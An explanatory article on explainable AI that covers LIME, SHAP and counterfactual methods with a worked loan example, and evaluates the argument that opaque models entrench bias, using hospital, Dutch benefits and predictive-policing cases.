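# Explainable AI for black-box decisions: trustworthiness, faithfulness and reliability

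## Black-box models and the ways of explaining them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a model produced a given output. It matters most when the output helps decide something about a person, such as whether they get a loan, leave intensive care or get a job interview. Explaining a system's output was also a problem before machine learning, but a milder one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, quote a rule from MYCIN, an early medical system: if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. People wrote that rule by hand, and a doctor could read it and disagree. A model that learns from data often has no such rules to read. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*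 that research on explaining these models became an organised field with a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

People demand that explainable AI be trustworthy, faithful and reliable. A system is trustworthy if it can do what people expect of it, whether or not anyone trusts it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model did. A model is reliable if it performs dependably under stated conditions, and an explanation method is reliable if it gives consistent answers across repeated runs, near-identical cases and reasonable choices of settings.

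### From a score to a decision

A predictive model calculates a number from recorded facts about a case, usually the estimated probability of an event. To build a learned model, developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called weights, and then run an optimisation procedure that changes the weights until the outputs fit past cases with known outcomes.

An organisation turns the model's number into a decision by applying a rule, typically a cut-off. The cut-off is a policy choice. If a lender lowers the maximum risk it accepts, it refuses more people with the same model. In other settings, a person reads the number and decides. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care. Coordinators use the prediction when they choose whom to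 move to another ward.

The loan example is a small invented credit model with three yes-or-no inputs:

risk = 0.25 × (high debt) + 0.35 × (high debt and postcode P) + 0.30 × (short job tenure)

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true of the applicant and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

| Debt | Postcode | Job tenure | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
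| Low | Any | Long | 0 | Accept |
| Low | Any | Short | 0.30 | Accept |
| High | Outside P | Long | 0.25 | Accept |
| High | Outside P | Short | 0.55 | Refuse |
| High | P | Long | 0.60 | Refuse |
| High | P | Short | 0.90 | Refuse |

An applicant with high debt and a long-held job who lives in P scores 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, and the lender refuses the loan. Someone with the same debt and job history who lives outside P scores 0.25 and gets the loan. Living in P raises the score only when debt is high. Statisticians call this kind of joint effect an interaction, and interactions cause much of the difficulty in explaining models.

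### Three sources of opacity

The loan formula fits on one line, but it could still be a black box to the applicant. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm: it is kept secret, they lack the technical skill, or it is too complex even for experts.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a model is a black box. A lender may keep its formula to itself, and Wachter and colleagues list the usual grounds for doing so, which are protecting trade secrets, protecting other people's privacy, and preventing applicants from gaming the formula. Lack of skill is a separate obstacle, because most applicants would not understand the lender's code even if they could read it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about code releases in general. Complexity is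 a third obstacle. Wachter and colleagues trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights, while large language models have billions.

The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much when a model is too complex for experts to understand. A model can also be clear to one group and opaque to another. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish opacity to developers, to specialists in the subject and to lay users. Researchers designed most explanation methods to deal with complexity, but many need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so an outsider with that access can also apply them to a secret model.

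### Local or global, built in or added afterwards

Surveys classify explanations by a few distinctions, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sets out. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the logic of the whole model. The table above is global because it gives the decision for every possible application. An explanation of why one applicant in P was refused is local.

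The other main division is between explanations that are built into the model and those produced afterwards. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, so the calculation itself is the explanation. The loan formula is of this type, and some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only such models. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards, by a separate method or as the model's own written account. It is often the only option for large language models because, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent. Some post-hoc methods use the internal structure of one type of model, while others are "model-agnostic", meaning they work on anything that turns inputs into outputs.

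Suppose now that the loan formula is hidden. We still know the true rule, so we can check each post-hoc method's explanation against it.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

A model may be too tangled to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. The method makes altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off, runs every copy through the black box, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

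ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, g is a candidate simple model, and πx is the weighting that defines what counts as close to the case x. L measures how badly g matches f in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The method therefore trades fidelity against simplicity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues set a cap on the number of inputs that g may use.

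The refused applicant has two features to switch off, the high debt and the address in P. That gives four copies:

- unchanged, with a score of 0.60;
- same debt outside P, 0.25;
- low debt in P, 0;
- low debt outside P, 0.

If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives debt a coefficient of 0.425 and postcode 0.175. It misses each true score by 0.0875, because an additive formula cannot reproduce an interaction. If the weighting is so steep that the copy with both inputs changed hardly counts, the coefficients become 0.60 and 0.35. The fit is then almost exact for the three nearer copies, but it predicts a risk of about minus 0.35 for a person with low debt outside P. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity and note that it does not imply global fidelity. If the simplicity term limits the explanation to one input, the explanation keeps debt and omits the postcode.

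### Shapley values: dividing the score among the inputs

LIME is one form of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. The other widely used form is SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP adapts Shapley values from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

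The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference case to compare the applicant with. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the applicant's values and records how much the score changes at each step. When inputs interact, these changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all orders.

The baseline applicant has low debt, is outside P and has long tenure, with every input and the score equal to 0. The refused applicant also has long tenure, so tenure never changes the score and its share is 0. That leaves two orders to consider, one starting with debt and the other with P.

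| Order | Share of debt | Share of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then postcode | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Postcode first, then debt | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.175 |

The shares add up to 0.60, the applicant's full score. For n inputs the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

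Lundberg and Lee showed, using earlier results from game theory, that this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The baseline value and the shares sum to the model's output. An input that is missing from the case gets nothing. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. They also derived a weighting under which a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values. (The equal-weight fit above gave the same numbers only because it had just two inputs.)

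The theorem determines how to divide the score only after someone has chosen a baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction. If the baseline in the loan example were instead a person with high debt outside P, the starting score would be 0.25, the postcode would receive the remaining 0.35, and debt would receive nothing. An exact calculation can also require too much computation. It needs the score for every subset of inputs, and thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

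A Shapley value is also easy to misread. Moving out of P would cut the applicant's score by 0.35, but the applicant might take the Shapley value of 0.175 as the size of that cut.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant earning £30,000 a year learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this without knowing how the model works. In the earlier loan example, either of two changes would reverse the refusal on its own. An address outside P would bring the score to 0.25, and low debt would bring it to 0.

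For a larger model a computer has to search for such changes. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that makes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here y′ is the desired score and d is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The search raises λ step by step until the altered case comes close enough to y′. Much depends on d. They recommend dividing each change by the typical spread of that input in the data and adding up the results, which favours changes to a few inputs over small changes to all of them.

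In the law-school experiment by Wachter and colleagues, a search with a plain distance measure produced counterfactuals with fractional and negative values for a race variable that the dataset codes as 0 or 1. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade-point average of minus 1.6. A useful counterfactual has to describe a possible person. It should also describe a change the person can achieve, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer to offer several. For example, a tenant who can't pay off a debt may be able to move, while a homeowner may find it easier to deal with the debt.

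### Written self-explanations

With a language model there is a cheaper route, which is to ask it. Afroogh and colleagues use the term self-explanation for the justification that a language model produces for its own output. Suppose the lender swaps its formula for a language model, which turns down the same applicant and, on request, generates a sentence about debt being too high. The sentence is readable and may be correct. But the model produces it as further text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the refusal. The postcode could have tipped the balance without appearing in the text at all. (Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, its chain of thought, raises a related difficulty.)

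Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish "introspective" explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from "post-hoc rationalisation", which consists of what an outside observer could infer. They warn that the recipient may be unable to tell them apart. They consider a plausible story good enough when a service robot has surprised its owner, but for compliance and accident investigation they want the true reason.

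### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The right explanation therefore depends on the recipient. Developers mostly want to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was unreliable and what to fix.

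Professional users, such as loan officers and doctors, must decide how far to follow a particular output. Their needs change over time. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it and later, during treatment, wants the reasoning about an individual patient. For the person affected, Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a different result next time.

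Regulators and auditors are concerned with the whole system. In the loan example, they would want to know how the postcode term affects decisions across all applicants, which no single refusal can show. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators' and auditors' need for formality and accountability may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions, and no interviewee reported a global method in deployment. In a more recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% wanted explanations to enhance trust and 52.9% wanted them for debugging, while only 8.8% mentioned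 compliance with regulations. Feature attribution was the most popular family of methods, at 70.6%, but respondents named 16 techniques within it. More respondents had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research backed it (29.4%). The survey's sample is small, and people who like these tools were probably more inclined to answer.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, reports that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME output to highlight the features most relevant to their stakeholders. In the loan example, the lender would then decide whether the applicant sees the postcode.

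## The argument that unexplained decisions entrench bias

People who want organisations to explain their models often argue from discrimination. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) puts the worry in general terms: opaque decision systems can mask errors, entrench bias and obscure discrimination, and keep all of it going. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, draws a conclusion for governments. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) holds that any system a government uses to support consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable. Written out in full, the argument runs:

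1. Models learn from past decisions and from proxies, so they can absorb past bias.
2. Opacity hides what they have learned.
3. Organisations repeat a model's decisions at scale, and those decisions shape the data that later models learn from.
4. The people harmed cannot see or challenge the cause.
5. An explanation would expose the cause.
6. So organisations must explain consequential decisions.

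The first four premises describe a problem, and the fifth is that explanation is the remedy. The evidence is much better for the problem than for the remedy.

### Bias from past decisions and from proxies

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had more applicants than it could handle in the 1980s. The school developed a computer program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had done so.

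Bias can also enter through the choice of target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better.

US hospitals provided a real, large-scale case of this. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk models to choose patients, and by industry estimates such models score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward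 patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers reasoned that if the score measures need, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally sick on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the risk score, E is the average, and H is the patient's health in the year the score is meant to predict, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

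The model did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a proxy for illness. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to getting care, such as transport and childcare, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. The model therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted cost accurately.

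To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. They changed only the target, keeping the same method and the same inputs, which still excluded race.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
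| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, from a simulation. In the simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The increase measures the size of the gap, and none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%.

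The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined cost with health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, while picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

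### What officials and outsiders could see

Secrecy hinders people looking for bias. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers outside a company can document a disparity but usually have to guess at its cause, because they lack the training data and the target. The Markup (2021), a US news outlet, found that few independent studies of predictive-policing software existed because the companies had not released their raw data. Complexity is less of an obstacle than people often suppose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that an organisation can disclose much about even the most technically opaque model. For example, one sentence stating that the hospital model predicted cost would have told a careful reader where to look.

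In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the officials who checked applications flagged by a risk model were also not told why the model had flagged them. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments from them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the administration used the model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority had already ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

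An explanation listing the main factors in each score would have shown every official who opened a file that nationality was one of them. The case supports the argument in this respect, but the model determined only which applications officials checked. The administration read the law as all-or-nothing, so parents who lacked proof of payment for just a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which excluded them from ordinary repayment plans. Some of the families came to officials' attention without the model. In one investigation, begun in 2014, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

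In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts. A full explanation of every risk score might have ended the use of nationality years earlier, but it would not have changed the repayment rule, which parents, officials and judges all knew about.

The people harmed usually know even less about a decision than officials do. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when a decision is opaque, people struggle to work out whether they were discriminated against because of, say, their racial origin. In the hospital case, patients would have had to know that a score existed before they could object to it. Even then, a patient's own file would not have revealed the bias. An accurate explanation of one Black patient's low score would have listed her diagnoses, her medicines and her modest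 past costs. The injustice appears only when someone compares her with white patients who have the same score. Individual explanations therefore do little to help people harmed by this sort of bias, even when the law gives them a right to receive them.

### Feedback loops

The best-known support for the claim that bias reinforces itself comes from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police send patrols there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. National survey data combined with a synthetic population of Oakland suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Yet the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at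 about twice the rate of white residents.

Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The extra records went into the next day's data, and the forecasts increasingly concentrated on the places already targeted.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. In their simplest model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one of them at random, with probabilities equal to the districts' shares of past crime records. An officer who goes to A finds a crime 10% of the time, and one who goes to B finds a crime 11% of the time. Each crime found adds a record. If B has a share s of the existing records, its share of new records will on average be

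0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

Police ought to spend 11/21 of their time in B, or 52.4%. The formula gives this instead:

| B's share of existing records | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

If the districts start with equal records, the first new records are in proportion to their crime rates. But these records raise B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next records, and B's share keeps growing beyond the correct proportion. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer ends up going only to B, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher. If the two rates are equal, the process settles on a random split that depends on the starting records, so the police never learn that the districts are alike.

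Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive no matter where officers patrol, but they did not remove it in simulations with the Oakland data. Of the patrols split between the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7%. It received all of them when the only data were crimes that officers discovered themselves. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error, but the process still converged on the wrong split.

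Ensign and colleagues also found a repair, in which the police keep each record of a discovered crime with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols and discard the rest. Records from B then accumulate in proportion to 0.11 × s × (1 − s) and records from A in proportion to 0.10 × (1 − s) × s, so the ratio is 11 to 10 whatever s is. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its forecasts were noisy but stayed around roughly the right level. The repair may fail if officers don't find crime, or residents don't report it, in proportion to how much there is.

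These are simulations, and the one randomised test did not support them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a patrol map drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target boxes, but recorded crime also roughly doubled there, and arrests per crime did not rise in any division.

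Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the PredPol algorithm, though the design of the experiment is sound. The experiment shows only that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Each division's trial lasted only five to eight months, which is short for a process that builds up over time. The software used reports of burglary and car crime, which mostly come from victims. For drug offences and other crimes that police find by looking for them, the researchers themselves say that pessimism may be warranted.

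Lum answers the point about victims' reports in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Neighbourhoods differ in how often they report crime, so those records may be skewed too. Even if the data were representative at first, adding the extra crime that patrols find would make them unrepresentative. Lum is right about this mechanism, but how fast the feedback loop runs in a real city remains an open question.

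A similar problem arises in lending, where bias can become entrenched without growing. Ensign and colleagues note that a hiring model gets feedback only on the people the employer hired. Likewise, a lender learns only whether the people it lends to repay. In the loan example, the lender refuses everyone in postcode P who has high debt, so it will never find out whether they would have repaid. If the 0.35 that the formula adds for high debt in P is a mistake, no future data will correct it.

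None of these loops depends on opacity. PredPol had published its algorithm, which used only the type, place and time of past crimes. A police chief who asked why the software had picked a district could have learned the complete and true reason, that the district had the most recorded crime lately, and it would have sounded like a good reason to send a patrol.

### Whether an explanation would expose the cause

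Explanations sometimes reveal that a model made a decision for a bad reason. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that their text classifier relied on message headers. But these successes usually involve a flaw that people recognise immediately, or one that the researchers planted and then looked for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They trained neural networks to rely on a planted shortcut. In one task, a network sorted hand X-rays into age groups, and the researchers had pasted a hospital tag on the training images of prepubescent children. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups. They counted the network as defective only if more than 85% of those images switched to the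 pre-puberty group. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The researchers tried three kinds of explanation on these networks. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that mattered to the output. Concept activation measures the influence of a concept that the user names, such as "tag". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected the output. When users knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, attribution maps highlighted it. None of the methods reliably revealed the defect when the test images had no tag, as is likely when an engineer has never heard of the problem. Attribution and concept activation were poor at detecting the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it directly. Attribution maps also wrongly highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it.

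Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who were not warned about shortcuts gave the defective classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation of any kind. The explanations made these participants somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among the participants who were warned, only those using concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

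*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It criticises the earlier measurements as hard to interpret and proposes a different test. On that test, explanations often contained substantial information about a network's reliance on a shortcut, but in forms that people could not perceive. The original measurements are compatible with this result. For the hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four attribution methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between defective and sound networks. Their similarity scores were between 0.35 and 0.39, on a scale where identical images score 1. A person looking at the maps could not tell what was wrong, but a second computer program might be able to.

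All of this concerns images, but most decisions about people use tables of named inputs. An attribution for the loan example would list "postcode" next to 0.175, which is much easier to notice than a patch of pixels. The reader would still need to know that P is, say, a mainly immigrant neighbourhood. No attribution would have helped with the hospital model, because the fault was in the target. Even a perfect attribution would only have divided the predicted cost correctly among the inputs, without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

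Research papers tend to claim more than this evidence supports. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and grouped their claims about fairness into seven types. It found that the claims were often vague, did not define fairness, or did not match what the methods can do. It recommends treating explanation as one of many tools for making decisions fairer.

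### Finding bias by comparing outcomes

The strongest objection to the argument is that Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in an algorithm without explaining any of its scores. They compared how sick people in different groups were at the same score. If the field's best-known discovery of bias did not require explanations, it is unclear why the remedy should be explanation rather than an audit of outcomes.

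Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) generalise this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They accept that nobody can tell what a learned model will do by reading its code, but argue that nobody needs to, because an investigator can examine the training data, check what the model was trained to predict, and run it on altered cases. In the loan example, it is enough to resubmit the refused application with only the postcode changed, and the model accepts it.

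A recent welfare case supports the objection. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for closer scrutiny. To avoid another benefits scandal, the city chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs and left out nationality and gender. Tests still showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced that gap. In a live pilot the new version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. The developers could follow how each input affected a score, but a comparison of error rates between groups revealed both biases.

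One practical reply is that an outcome audit needs data that outsiders seldom have. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target, each patient's race and independent measurements of health, and they call the opportunity rare. A rejected job applicant or a local newspaper has none of this.

An audit can also show that a gap exists without showing its source. Kleinberg and colleagues list the possible sources: the screening rule, the target, the choice of inputs, a failure to predict the target well, or real differences between groups that arose before anyone applied. The law may treat each source differently. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause only because they knew what the developers had trained the model to predict. That knowledge is a form of transparency about how people built the model, but it does not explain any single decision.

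Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, add a third reply. A model can satisfy every standard test of fair outcomes and still reach its decisions in an unfair way. The loan example shows how this can happen with the simplest test, equal refusal rates. Suppose 100 people apply from P, 20 of them with high debt. The lender refuses all 20. Another 100 apply from outside P, 40 of them with high debt, and half of those 40 have short job tenure. The lender refuses only the applicants with both, which again makes 20. The refusal rates are identical. Yet someone in P with high debt and a steady job gets a refusal, while an identical applicant elsewhere gets the loan. An auditor who looked only at the totals would pass this lender. (Popoola and Sheppard doubt, however, that post-hoc methods can certify that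 a model's reasoning is fair.)

Auditing and explaining also overlap more than the objection suggests. The two-application test that detects the postcode's effect is a counterfactual explanation, and LIME and SHAP likewise work by altering inputs and measuring how the score changes. The difference is that an auditor runs the comparison over thousands of applications and can see a pattern, while an applicant receives one result.

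### Human deciders are opaque too

Another objection is that the human decisions models replace are opaque too. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how hard it is to prove that a human manager discriminated. People lie about their reasons, and psychological research suggests that they often do not know them and invent them afterwards. A court can rerun a model's decision with the applicant's sex changed, which it cannot do with a hiring manager's. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, whether people who demand more of algorithms than of humans are applying a double standard. They argued that we should expect the sort of explanation from algorithms that we accept from one another, in terms of reasons, since we do not ask a judge to explain a ruling by describing her neurons.

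Requiring explanations could also do harm if it keeps a fairer model out of use. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of decisions in New York about whom to jail before trial. It found that an algorithm could in principle cut the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

This objection succeeds against anyone who treats human judgment as the transparent alternative, but it is weaker against the demand for explanation itself. Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic only if rules force organisations to store a model's training data and other components and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Scale also matters, because a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to one desk, and a colleague may decide differently,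 whereas every hospital that buys a cost-based model gets the same error.

Unexplained decisions can also make it unclear who is responsible. Lum and Isaac observe that a police chief could once be expected to justify where patrols went, but software lets the department point to a scientific-looking machine instead. Brand and Nannini (2023) make a related moral argument in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* A bank employee who judges a loan application owes the applicant a decision based on reasons that both could accept if they swapped places. An employee who approves a model's recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it can only answer that the AI said so, and has become the system's instrument. On this view, people already had a duty to have reasons before they used models, so requiring explanations when a model is used is not a double standard. The duty would hold even if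 the model were unbiased. Brand and Nannini add that an explanation serves this purpose only if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision.

### The version that survives

The original argument fails where it concludes that explaining individual decisions would remedy hidden bias. The worst bias in the hospital model could not be seen in any single case, the policing feedback loop would continue even with full disclosure, and raters who had not been warned about shortcuts did not reject the dog-breed classifier.

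A narrower argument withstands the objections. Models can absorb bias from their data and targets, and their decisions can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would correct them. Outsiders cannot find such bias without access to the model. Organisations that use models for consequential decisions should therefore record what the model predicts, what data it learned from and how its errors fall on different groups, and let someone independent test the model. In lending and policing, they also need a way to learn about the cases that the model steers them away from, such as granting a few loans that it would refuse.

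Explanations of individual decisions have a smaller role in this version of the argument, but audits do not replace them. An explanation can show an official that nationality raised a score, or show an applicant that the lender has the wrong debt on file. An audit that averages over thousands of cases can miss both. But explanations can reveal such things only if they are faithful. If the Dutch officials had received explanations that left out nationality, they would have trusted the scores more without having better reason to.

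## Trustworthiness, and whether explanations help people judge it

Organisations often want explanations because they hope people will then trust their models, but this trust is a benefit only if the models are trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines the difference between trust and trustworthiness precisely enough for researchers to test it. In most experiments, explanations made people follow a model's advice more often but did little to help them recognise when the advice was wrong.

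### Trust in a stated promise

According to Jacovi and Miller, a person trusts a model if they believe it will behave in a particular way and accept that they could be harmed if it doesn't. Jacovi and Miller call this expected behavior a contract. It can be explicit or implicit, but anyone who discusses trust has to state it, because a model can satisfy one contract and violate another. In the loan example, an officer could reasonably trust the formula to predict defaults but not to treat applicants the same regardless of where they live.

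Trust in this sense requires risk. The loan officer risks lending to somebody who defaults. The applicant risks losing a loan they would have repaid, but Jacovi and Miller count applicants as trusting the model only if they can choose whether to use it. Most can't, so they bear its errors whatever they believe about it. Experiments commonly ask people whether they trust a model that performs a trivial task, but these don't measure trust in this sense because the participants have nothing to lose.

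Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is the model's capacity to keep the contract. A person can trust a trustworthy model for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a company that spends a large budget on both an accurate model and a polished interface. A user trusts the model because they like the interface, and the model does predict well. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would trust a much worse model just as much if it had the same interface. Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change the trust.

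This definition suggests a test. Researchers measure how far people trust a model, make the model better or worse without telling them, and measure again:

warranted trust = T(good model) − T(bad model)

Here T is the level of trust, such as the share of the model's recommendations that people follow. An explanation helps people judge a model only if it widens this gap. If it raises both terms equally, people trust the model more but are no better at judging when to trust it.

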